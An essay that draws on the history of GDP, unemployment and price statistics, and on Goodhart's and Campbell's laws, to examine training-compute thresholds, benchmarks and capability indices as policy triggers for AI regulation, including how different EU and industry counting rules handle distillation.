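# What the history of official economic statistics suggests about indicators of AI progress

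## Official statistics, AI indicators and what a policy trigger is

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces using set methods and that governments, businesses and courts accept as the record. The best known are gross domestic product (GDP), the unemployment rate and the consumer price index, which all describe the economy. Each is an indicator, a published number that people use to represent something nobody can observe directly, such as the living costs of a whole country. Over the past century governments have written these indicators into pensions, benefit rules and limits on public borrowing, giving many people a reason to care what the figures are.

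Researchers and companies measure AI progress by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, scoring models on standard tests and combining the scores into indices. Legislators and AI developers have begun to make duties depend on some of these figures. The indicators are new, and few of them come from a public body. Economic statistics have been used, disputed and corrected for much longer, so they offer some evidence about what may happen to AI indicators, although the comparison holds better in some places than in others.

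### GDP, unemployment and consumer prices

The glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the American figure, defines GDP as the value of final goods and services produced within the United States. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. *Gross Domestic Product* gives the example of a coat, which GDP includes without separately adding the fabric, dyes, buttons and zippers that went into it. If a tailor buys $5 of buttons and sells the coat for $100, GDP rises by $100, not $105, because the price of the coat already covers the buttons. Statisticians can reach the same total by adding up what each business contributes beyond its purchases from other businesses ($5 from the button maker, $95 from the tailor), or by adding up spending by households, investors and government together with exports minus imports.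 The European Union uses GDP to judge whether a member state has borrowed too much. Its rules set a reference value of 3% of GDP for a government's annual deficit, and a country that exceeds it can face a formal procedure.

The US unemployment rate, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is the share of the labour force that has no job, is available for work and has looked for it in the past four weeks. It comes from a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households, or roughly 110,000 individuals, rather than from claims for unemployment benefit, which cover only people who have applied. Someone who gives up looking leaves the labour force, so the rate can fall even though nobody has found work. In many states, workers who have used up their ordinary unemployment insurance can draw further weeks of it when the state's unemployment rate is high enough.

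A consumer price index tracks the prices households pay. Statisticians collect the prices of a large basket of goods and services, weight each item by how much households spend on it, and compare the basket's cost with its cost in a reference period. If the basket cost 100 then and costs 103 now, the index is 103 and prices have risen 3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes the American index, and the government uses a version of it to set the yearly increase in Social Security pensions.

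### Training compute, benchmarks and capability indices

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. No statistical office publishes it. Developers sometimes disclose their figures, and outside researchers estimate the rest. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

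Training compute is a measurable proxy for what a model can do and how dangerous that might be. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of controls meant to keep AI out of weapons, objects that the danger depends on capability, intent and the setting in which someone deploys the system. A rule based on one number will therefore miss harmful systems below the threshold and catch harmless ones above it. That seems right, but compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

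A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, that anyone can use to compare models. Universities, non-profit groups and companies all write benchmarks, and model developers often run the tests and publish the scores themselves. Several leading developers have committed to stronger safeguards for any model whose test results reach a certain level. Governments also rely on such tests. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the evaluation regimes of the EU AI Act and the UK AI Safety Institute both depend, at some level, on benchmark results being valid measures of underlying capability. If the results are not valid, a model could be approved on the basis of a good score that misrepresents its abilities and risks.

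A capability index combines results from several benchmarks into a single score, much as a price index combines many prices. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) describes one meant to help judge how far AI could change a given industry or firm, and so where adopting it might be profitable. Its design borrows openly from consumer price indices. When the five leading models average more than 90% on a benchmark, the next annual update replaces it with a harder one and links the old series to the new over a 90-day overlap. In March 2026 one of the planned replacements was FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which the score then stood at 40.3%. By September models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Statisticians also replace goods in a price index, but not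 usually because their prices have reached a limit.

### Policy triggers

A policy trigger is a rule under which a payment, duty or restriction starts or stops when an indicator meets a stated condition. The value at which this happens is the threshold. Examples include the rule that adds extra weeks of unemployment insurance, the European deficit rule and the rule that attaches duties to 10^25 FLOP.

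The yearly pension increase, by contrast, moves in step with the price index. If the index is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, pensions are wrong by about a tenth of a percent. Under a policy trigger, an error of the same size has no effect when the indicator is far from the threshold, but near the threshold it can change whether the policy is triggered. The same is true of deliberate changes to the number, so a trigger concentrates the incentive to alter an indicator among those close to the threshold.

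A threshold also creates categories. *The LLM Mirage* argues that once a rule has sorted systems into regulated and unregulated, institutions come to treat the two groups as real, even where the harms within each vary widely. A model just over the threshold is in the same category as one a hundred times larger.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the slogan

The best-known warning about using indicators in this way comes from British monetary policy. In the 1960s economists found what looked like a dependable relationship linking the amount of money people and firms held to incomes, prices and interest rates. If the relationship was stable, a central bank could hope to steer spending and inflation by controlling the quantity of money. In 1971 the Bank of England abandoned its ceilings on commercial banks' lending and ended the agreements by which the big banks had fixed their interest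 rates.

Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a research paper from the Bank's Economic Section, estimated the old equations on data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to predict the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of those, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which ought to happen about one time in twenty. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, did much better, with only two errors of that size. Hacche attributed the M3 errors to banks that, free to compete, had started bidding for large deposits and issuing certificates of deposit, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold. Adding the interest rate on those certificates to the equation helped explain the growth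 of M3.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, stated the general lesson at a conference in Sydney in 1975: a regularity that economists have observed in the data will tend to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His conference paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), described the British experience since 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". A later first-person account, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), adds that many central banks had targeted whichever measure of money had shown the steadiest link to national income. By 1975 many of these links had broken, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen.

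Goodhart's law rests on less evidence than its fame would suggest. Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have upset some of the relationships anyway. Hacche attributes the failure of the M3 equation to a banking reform rather than to any attempt to hit a number for M3, so the results fit the law only loosely. They do show that a relationship that held under one set of rules can fail soon after the authorities change the rules.

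The figures for M3 still measured M3, but the link between M3 and the things the Bank cared about broke down.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a different conclusion at about the same time. Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" whatever activity people use it to monitor. A case Campbell took from research on the police illustrates both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which corrupted the number. They could also raise it in a way that corrupted justice too, by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including,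 it seems, some they had not committed.

The version of the law that most people now quote came later, in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is easier to remember than either original, but it claims much more, because it covers every measure and every target and makes no allowance for degree. Goodhart was writing about a relationship between two quantities and what happens when an authority tries to use it for control. Campbell was writing about people with a stake in the result, and claimed only that corruption becomes more likely the more the number matters.

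Writers on AI tend to cite Goodhart and Strathern, but the problem they describe is closer to Campbell's. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for instance, argues that a benchmark is valid only while its scores track the underlying capability, and that the link weakens when developers train on data containing the test questions, report results selectively or tune a model to please its raters. In all three cases, people with an interest in the score distort it.

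*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy and a goal can diverge. In the regressional variant, selecting the cases with the highest proxy values also selects for lucky errors, so the goal falls short of what the proxy suggests. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where conditions differ from those in which people first observed its relationship to the goal. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal. In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims breaks it, usually knowing which proxy the regulator will use.

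The British money equations look like the causal variant and the police clearance rates like the adversarial one, though Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the four variants often occur together. Only the regressional variant is unavoidable, because every imperfect measure contains some error. Suppose that test scores equal true ability plus random error, and that both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Models that score 10 points above the average will be, on average, only 5 points above it in ability, even if nobody has cheated.

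Whether choosing the highest scorer still helps depends on how common very large errors are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting on the proxy stays useful, however strong the selection, if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection first stops helping and then does harm, because more of the top scores come from the cases with the biggest errors.

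### A worked example of bunching

A small calculation shows how a policy trigger produces the adversarial variant. Suppose a duty costing 10 applies to any firm whose indicator is above 100, and a firm can lower its indicator at a cost of 2 per unit. A firm with a true value of 103 can pay the 10, or spend 6 to lower its indicator to 100 and avoid the duty.

| True value | Cost of coming down to 100 | Duty avoided | Net gain |
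|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 103 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 105 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 107 | 14 | 10 | −4 |

Every firm with a true value between 100 and 105 gains by getting its published figure down to 100. Firms above 105 do better to pay the duty, and firms at or below 100 have no reason to act. Suppose there are 200 firms spread evenly between 90 and 110, ten to each unit. The true values of 100 firms are above the threshold, but the published figures show only 50 there, with another 50 at exactly 100 and none between 100 and 105. Economists call this pile-up bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. The 50 firms at 100 have spent a total of 250 to avoid duties of 500.

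The width of the affected range is the cost of the duty divided by the cost of moving one unit, here 10 / 2 = 5. If the duty doubles to 20, firms as high as 110 will move. If the duty stays at 10 but moving costs 4 per unit, only firms below 102.5 will. Distortion is therefore worst when a heavy duty depends on a number that is cheap to change.

The arithmetic is the same whether a firm reduces what the indicator measures or only makes it look smaller, but the difference is large for the public. If the indicator counts tonnes of a pollutant, the bunching is a partial success when firms emit less of it, but the rule achieves nothing when they move the emissions to a subsidiary that nobody counts.

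A threshold also destroys information that a sliding scale can preserve. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modelled people who are scored by a formula, such as a lender's credit score, and can manipulate the figures they report. Like the firms above, each person weighs the gain in score against the known cost of manipulation. In the simplest case, the cost is c/2 times the square of the change, and the formula gives the reported figure a weight of β. Everyone then raises the figure by β/c, whatever its true value. With a weight of 2 and c equal to 1, each person adds 2 to the figure and 4 to the score. The ranking of the applicants does not change, and a lender who knows the costs can recover the honest scores by subtracting 4 from each. But each applicant has still spent 2 on the manipulation, and they will all keep doing it, because anyone who stopped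 alone would drop 4 points relative to the others.

No such correction works for a threshold, because the firms with true values of 101 and 104 both report 100, and a regulator who knows exactly what manipulation costs still cannot tell them apart. Even on a sliding scale, the correction works only if the lender knows those costs, and real applicants differ in how easily they can manipulate their figures.

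### Inflation targeting as a counterexample

The main objection is that some targets plainly work. Most large central banks now target inflation itself, raising or lowering interest rates to keep the increase in consumer prices near a stated figure, commonly 2% a year. The measured rate still shows what is happening to prices. If every measure became unreliable once it was a target, this one should have done so long ago.

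Davies's *goodhart as epistemologist* gives simpler examples of measures that stay reliable when they are targeted. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and the temperature remains a good guide to how warm the room is. The number of infections is likewise a safe measure of progress for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that Goodhart was among the international advisers on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have thought that all targets defeat themselves. On this reading, Goodhart's law concerns intermediate targets, quantities that an authority steers only because they seem related to what it wants. Sumner, an economist, reads the law the same way in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, a reply to a reader who had raised it as an objection to targeting national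 income.

So the slogan is wrong, or at least not universally true. But if a central bank holds inflation at 2% through good years and bad, inflation barely moves, and its past correlations with other quantities fade from the data. The inflation rate still measures rising prices accurately but becomes much less useful for predicting anything else, which is roughly what one would expect from Goodhart's original wording.

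The objection may not hold for other indicators, because inflation targeting has two advantages that many of them lack. One is that the inflation figure closely matches the goal. The other is that a central bank can affect prices through interest rates but does not collect the prices or calculate the index. A reader replying to Davies's later post observed that there would be obvious problems if it did. The same reader pointed out that nobody can count smallpox infections directly, only the cases that doctors detect and report, and that a health service could lower that count by testing less. Davies regards inaccurate measurement as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. Perhaps it is, but a doctored figure could mislead a regulator either way. Although Campbell's law is pessimistic, Campbell himself thought that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, and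 he urged researchers to study the institutions behind such indicators.

AI indicators do rather badly on both counts. Training compute is an indirect measure of capability, and the developer decides how much to use and how to count it. Benchmarks are more direct, but the developer trains the model being tested and often runs the test. A compute threshold also binds the company whose choices determine the number, whereas an inflation target binds the central bank, and the shops whose prices make up the index have nothing to gain by nudging it.

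When only a proxy is available, Davies favours several overlapping measures that managers regularly retire and replace, and that trigger a closer investigation instead of a high-stakes penalty. In the worked example, if crossing 100 led only to an inspection that cost the firm 2, the range of firms with a reason to stay below that threshold would shrink from five units to one.

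## Deciding what to count: output, unemployment and training compute

In the worked example, each firm had a true value that it could report honestly or disguise, but real indicators seldom have one. Before anyone can measure output, unemployment or training compute, someone has to decide what to count, and the best choice depends on what people want the number for.

### National income and war production

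In 1932 the US Senate passed a resolution from Robert La Follette directing the Commerce Department to estimate national income, the forerunner of GDP. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette believed that more federal spending would help end the Depression, and deciding where to spend the money required more information than the government then collected. The department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute. The US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) credits Kuznets with the text and the final estimates, which showed that national income had fallen by about half between 1929 and 1932.

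Kuznets warned in the opening chapter that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its national income, because the total does not show how people share the income or how hard and unpleasant they found the work of earning it. The estimates also left out unpaid housework. Kuznets acknowledged that this was a very large amount of useful work, but had no basis for valuing it. Kuznets had made a similar concession in an earlier article, *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences* (Columbia University Press). Kuznets thought that income in the full sense included the satisfaction people get from their own economic activity, but nobody could measure that, so an estimate had to be limited to the income that people received and consumed.

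Kuznets wanted the measure to be closer to welfare. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, an online essay, quotes a 1937 passage favouring estimates that would subtract all armaments spending from national income. The essay also quotes the economist Diane Coyle on why this view lost. Within a few years the president wanted a measure of the economy's total capacity to produce. Under the pre-war definitions, the economy would appear to shrink whenever the output of private consumption goods fell, even if arms output grew by more than civilian output fell.

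In 1942 the Commerce Department's national income staff, under Milton Gilbert, began publishing a measure of gross national product that counted everything the government bought as final output, including tanks and bombers. Planners could compare the proposed war programme with total production and work out how much would remain for civilians.

By the end of the war, Kuznets no longer proposed leaving military production out. Kuznets (1945), in *Treatment of Output*, argued that any estimate of national product rests on a view of what the economy is for, so the statistician has to act as a social philosopher, however reluctantly. In wartime, supplying the armed forces could defensibly be seen as a purpose equal to supplying consumers, as the main purpose, or as a means of protecting later consumption. Kuznets argued that statisticians could not avoid this choice by counting the steel and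 labour that went into the war effort, even though everyone agrees that such resources are productive. Resources have value only because of what people make with them, so counting them at their usual value assumes that a tank is as much a final product as the car that the same steel would have made.

On the third view, war goods resemble a factory or a flood barrier. A country adds to its stock of them in some years and runs it down in others, and only the net change belongs in net national product. Kuznets illustrated this with a thirty-year cycle between major wars, from 1939 to 1968, using actual figures up to 1943 and assumed ones afterwards. War output over the cycle totals $349.1 billion at 1939 prices. If the country uses this up evenly, it consumes about $11.6 billion a year. In 1943 it produced $50.2 billion of war goods, so the net addition was $38.6 billion, or $62.5 billion at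 1943 prices. In a quiet year after the war it produces only $6 billion, so its stock falls by $5.6 billion. The gains and losses cancel over the thirty years, so on this view a war cannot raise national product in the long run.

A second version treated supplies such as ammunition and clothing as used up at once, and durable items as wearing out over ten or twenty years. The two middle rows below are Kuznets's totals for the two versions. The top row is the sum of the components in the same source tables without war output, and the bottom row is the sum with all of it.

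| Treatment of war output | 1939 ($bn) | 1943 ($bn) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 70.8 | 87.6 | 24% |
| Treat it as capital with varied lifespans | 71.7 | 133.3 | 86% |
| Treat it as capital used up evenly over 30 years | 60.6 | 150.1 | 148% |
| Count all of it | 72.2 | 168.9 | 134% |

These figures are in current prices, so part of every increase is inflation. Even so, the same economy either grew by a quarter or more than doubled, depending on a decision about what to count, which better data could not settle.

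Kuznets and the department were still arguing in 1948, when Gilbert and three colleagues defended the official accounts, saying they were meant to measure production for economic analysis and did not need to measure welfare as well. The department's approach prevailed, and GDP still includes military spending. That approach was surely better for a planner in 1942, who needed to know how much the country could make. It is less useful for judging whether people are better off. Many readers have since used GDP for that purpose, despite the warning in the 1934 report.

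### Unemployment

The United States had no regular official count of the unemployed for most of the Depression. Trade unions, business groups and individual economists published rival estimates that differed by millions. Most of them estimated the labour force and subtracted the number of people in work, a method that magnifies small disagreements. If 40 million people have jobs, raising the labour force estimate by 4%, from 50 million to 52 million, raises the unemployment estimate by 20%, from 10 million to 12 million.

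The estimators also lacked a firm definition of the labour force. The census had traditionally counted "gainful workers", people who reported a usual occupation, whether or not they were working or looking for work at the time. In 1937 Congress ordered a special count, and postal workers delivered a card to every household for the unemployed to fill in and return. About 7.8 million people registered, including those on government work relief. A house-to-house check on a sample of postal routes found that many others had not registered, and put the total nearer 11 million. The cards were for people who were able to work and wanted a job. Wanting a job is a state of mind, so two people in the same position may report it differently.

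Statisticians at the Works Progress Administration, the federal agency that employed jobless people on public projects, tried asking about behaviour instead. Their monthly sample survey, which became official in 1940, asked what each person had done during a particular week. People who had worked were classed as employed, those who had not worked but had looked for work as unemployed, and most others as outside the labour force. The 1940 census used the same test. The unemployment count now included a student looking for a few hours' work but excluded a woman who wanted a job and had not looked for one.

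Interviewers also classed people who were not looking for work as unemployed if only a temporary illness kept them from looking, or if they believed there was no work in their community or line of work. The questionnaire did not ask about such beliefs, so their classification depended on whether they happened to mention them.

The intended use of the numbers also shaped how officials classified relief workers. People building roads for the Works Progress Administration worked for a wage, but officials counted them as unemployed because they wanted to know how many people lacked ordinary jobs and might need relief. In *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (1976), the economist Michael Darby recalculated the series with relief workers counted as employed, which lowered the 1936 unemployment rate from 16.9% to 9.9%. Darby's figure is more useful for measuring how many people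 were working, and the older one for measuring how far private employment had recovered, so historians who compare the New Deal with other recoveries have to say which they mean.

By 1961 advocates of federal spending and tax cuts were citing the unemployment rate, which had reached about 7% during a recession. That September *Reader's Digest*, one of the country's most widely read magazines, published an article by James Daniel that accused the government of exaggerating unemployment. Critics complained that the figures included teenagers seeking part-time work and wives whose husbands had jobs. They could also point to a 1957 change, when the government reclassified people on short layoffs, and people waiting to start a new job within a month, from employed to unemployed.

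President Kennedy appointed a committee of outside experts under the Berkeley economist Robert A. Gordon. Its report, *Measuring Employment and Unemployment* (1962), found no reason to doubt the statisticians' honesty. It also rejected the idea behind many of the complaints, that only people who badly needed a job should count as unemployed. The unemployment rate measured labour that people offered and employers did not use, and a teenager looking for work was offering labour whatever their parents earned. The committee thought the government should measure hardship separately. Some critics had suggested that American unemployment looked high beside European rates only because of how the Americans counted it. A study for the committee adjusted the foreign figures to American definitions, and the American rate was still well above those of Britain, France and West Germany.

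The committee gave the critics some support on one point. The survey's question about looking for work had no clear time limit, and people who weren't looking because they thought no work was available were counted as unemployed only if they volunteered that reason. The committee wanted the definition to rely as little as possible on opinion. After several years of trials, the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced the current rule in January 1967. To be counted as unemployed, a person must have taken a specific step to find work in the past four weeks, unless they are waiting to return from a layoff. The bureau stopped including people who had given up looking in the labour force and began to count them separately. Together, the changes had little effect on the overall unemployment rate.

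The new definition was easier to apply consistently, but critics could now make the opposite complaint, that the figure leaves out people who have given up on finding work. The bureau now publishes six measures. The broadest also counts people who want a job and have looked in the past year but not the past month, and part-time workers who would rather work full-time. Most news reports and laws still use the official rate.

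### The case for training compute

The computing operations used to train a model look easier to define than jobs or welfare, and the ease of counting them is a large part of the argument for using them to regulate AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute rises (patterns known as scaling laws), and lower error tends to go with greater capability. The compute figure is available before training starts, and a cloud provider can help verify it without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms.

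Heim and Koessler also think the measure is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute will usually end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. They accept that it is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Capability tests would track risk better, but they are harder to run and come later. So Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs.

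That seems a sensible division of labour, but the point about evasion holds only for a given training method and the operations that the developer has to count. If a developer can improve the model with compute that isn't counted, the count can fall without any loss of capability.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They would leave out later stages such as fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks or styles of answer. Their first reason is that the scaling laws describe pre-training compute. The second is that fine-tuning adds little to the total, usually about 1% and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. The third is that many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the compute would have to be measured each time. They acknowledge that improvements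 after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

The second reason is much weaker now, because developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said its reinforcement learning ran at the scale of pre-training. Leaving out reinforcement learning could halve the compute count for a model like that.

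### How developers calculate the figure

For a common type of language model, training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model that is only writing text does not adjust its parameters, so it uses about two operations per parameter for each token.

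By this formula, a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. The European Commission (2025) applied the formula to several small models in its guidelines on the AI Act. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much. The Commission used these estimates to help decide how much compute makes a model "general-purpose". The consultation draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to a comparison of the texts by the law firm Orrick (*EU Commission*, 2025), and the final guidelines raised this to 10^23.

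The other method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a maximum speed of 300 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the Commission assumed they achieved 50% of that speed and arrived at about 10^23 FLOP.

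The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an association of large AI developers, describes a rougher version that multiplies chip-days by the chips' maximum speed and ignores idle time. It would give the same image model about 2 × 10^23. The Forum suggests this version mainly for a first assessment and prefers the formula where precision matters. Still, two honest developers could report figures for identical training runs that differ by a factor of two because they used different methods.

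### The same model under different rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Now suppose that a larger model, with a trillion parameters, wrote one trillion of those tokens. Training on such synthetic data is a common form of distillation, in which the larger model is usually called the teacher and the smaller one the student. Writing the text took 2 × 10^12 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24, FLOP. If the developer has to count that as well, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student over the threshold even though the model is the same.

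Under Heim and Koessler's approach the answer is 9 × 10^24, because writing the data was not part of the student's pre-training. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations lead to the same figure, though less clearly, since they do not mention synthetic data or distillation. They exclude abandoned versions of a model because nothing from them is explicitly included in the final one. They also exclude operations that a developer repeats only to save memory, and allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which would not put this student above the threshold.

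The Commission's broader principle is that a provider should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A recital in the AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities to include. So the 2 × 10^24 operations used to generate the trillion tokens count, as do those used to generate any text that the developer threw away. If the developer kept only one token in ten, the teacher must have written 10 trillion tokens, using 2 × 10^25 operations, and the total would be 2.9 × 10^25. But the Commission does not require providers to count the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell from other public text. If the developer had taken the trillion tokens from a public collection, the total would return to 9 × 10^24.

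Providers also don't have to count the compute that trained the teacher, which can easily be the largest item. If the trillion-parameter teacher learned from 10 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as much as the student's. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this omission the distillation loophole. The first of their seven principles for accounting standards is to count all the costs and compute that a project expends. Like the Forum, they accept practical approximations, but this principle leaves much less room for exclusions. Under it, the total becomes 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the teacher was part of the same project.

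| Counting rule | Operations included | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Student's pre-training | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Student's training (no rule on synthetic data) | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission, public data | Student's training | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission, private data | Student's training and writing the data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
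| Casper and colleagues | Student's training, writing the data and training the teacher | 7.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Heim and Koessler thought that the details of measurement were not critical, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Counting the text generated by the teacher model supports their view, since it raises the total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, which is less than two months of growth at that rate. Counting the teacher itself matters much more, because it raises the total to 7.1 × 10^25, a difference of about eighteen months of growth.

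A regulator who uses compute as a proxy for capability has a good reason to count the teacher model's training compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that a student model with a strong teacher can gain more capability from each operation of its own training. Counting only the student's compute would then make it look less capable than it is. Under the Commission's general principle, the teacher's training should also count, since it clearly contributed to what the student can do.

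Leaving out the teacher's compute has practical advantages. A developer may be learning from another company's model and have no way of knowing how much compute went into it. One teacher may also have dozens of students, and each would be assigned the whole 6 × 10^25, including a tiny one that can do very little. Economists avoid counting the buttons twice when they value a coat, but double counting is less of a problem here because nobody adds up the training compute of all models to get a national total. However, a count dominated by the teacher's compute is a poor measure of the differences between its students. It would also be odd to assign the full amount to a small model that learned from a few thousand of the teacher's answers.

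"Project" is as hard to define as "seeking work" once was. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, developers use most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. The Forum and the Commission both exclude much of this. A rule that counts all the compute a project uses could include a good deal of it. Depending on which experiments belong to which project, the rule could more than double the figure even for a model trained without a teacher model. Such a total might be a good measure of a company's resources, but it would be a poorer guide to what a particular model can do.

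Another form of distillation exposes a gap in the Commission's list. A developer can train the student on ordinary text, rather than text written by the teacher, to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Running the teacher over all 15 trillion tokens to obtain those probabilities would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines exclude compute used to train a teacher but do not mention compute used to run one for this purpose. It seems to count under their general principle, but a developer close to the threshold might argue otherwise.

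The guidelines are not legally binding, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they will guide enforcement. The Commission can also change them. It published them on 18 July 2025, and its page for them listed no amended version in May 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A July 2026 summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, probably in error.

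Providers also have a wide margin for error, because the Commission accepts any method of estimation that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range wide enough to hide the compute used for all the synthetic data in the example. The Commission has good reason to allow some leeway, since developers have to make some estimates before training ends, and it does expect them to document their assumptions. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the EU on measuring and verifying compute, points to the need for standard methods.

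Developers could also separately report the compute used to train the student, generate synthetic data and train any teacher, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six measures of unemployment. The law would still have to apply its threshold to one total, but a regulator could see that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP had a teacher trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and choose to test the model anyway.

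## Combining measurements into one index: prices and AI capability

Training compute comes in a single unit, but prices and test scores are harder to add up. A price index has to combine the price of bread with rent, and a capability index may have to combine scores on physics problems with scores on software repairs, so whoever builds the index must decide how much each item counts.

### The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher formulas

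Suppose a household buys 10 loaves of bread at $1 each and 5 pounds of meat at $2 a pound. A year later bread still costs $1 but meat costs $3, and the household has switched to 14 loaves and 3 pounds of meat.

A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the first year's basket in the two years. A Paasche index does the same for the second year's basket. The Fisher index is the square root of their product. In the formulas, p is a price, q is a quantity, 0 is the first year, 1 is the second, and Σ is the sum over all goods.

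| Index | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ | (1×10 + 3×5) / (1×10 + 2×5) = 25/20 | 1.25 |
| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ | (1×14 + 3×3) / (1×14 + 2×3) = 23/20 | 1.15 |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | √(1.25 × 1.15) | about 1.20 |

So prices rose by 25%, 15% or 20%. If the household's tastes haven't changed, its choices suggest that its cost of living rose by between 15% and 25%. Both baskets would have cost $20 at the old prices, and it chose the first, so it presumably liked that one at least as much as the second. With $25 in the second year, it could buy the first basket again and be no worse off. With the $23 it actually spent, it got a basket it liked no better than the first. To live as well as before, it would therefore need between $23 and $25.

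The Fisher index falls inside that range, but it requires current quantities, which come from household spending surveys that take a long time to process. Monthly price indices therefore rely mostly on older quantities, as a Laspeyres index does. These indices tend to overstate the rise in living costs when people can switch to goods whose prices have risen less.

### Quality adjustment

Products also change. When a shop replaces a $500 washing machine with a better one at $550, the price has risen by 10% only if the improvements are worth nothing. A statistician who values them at $30 will record a rise of $20, or 4%.

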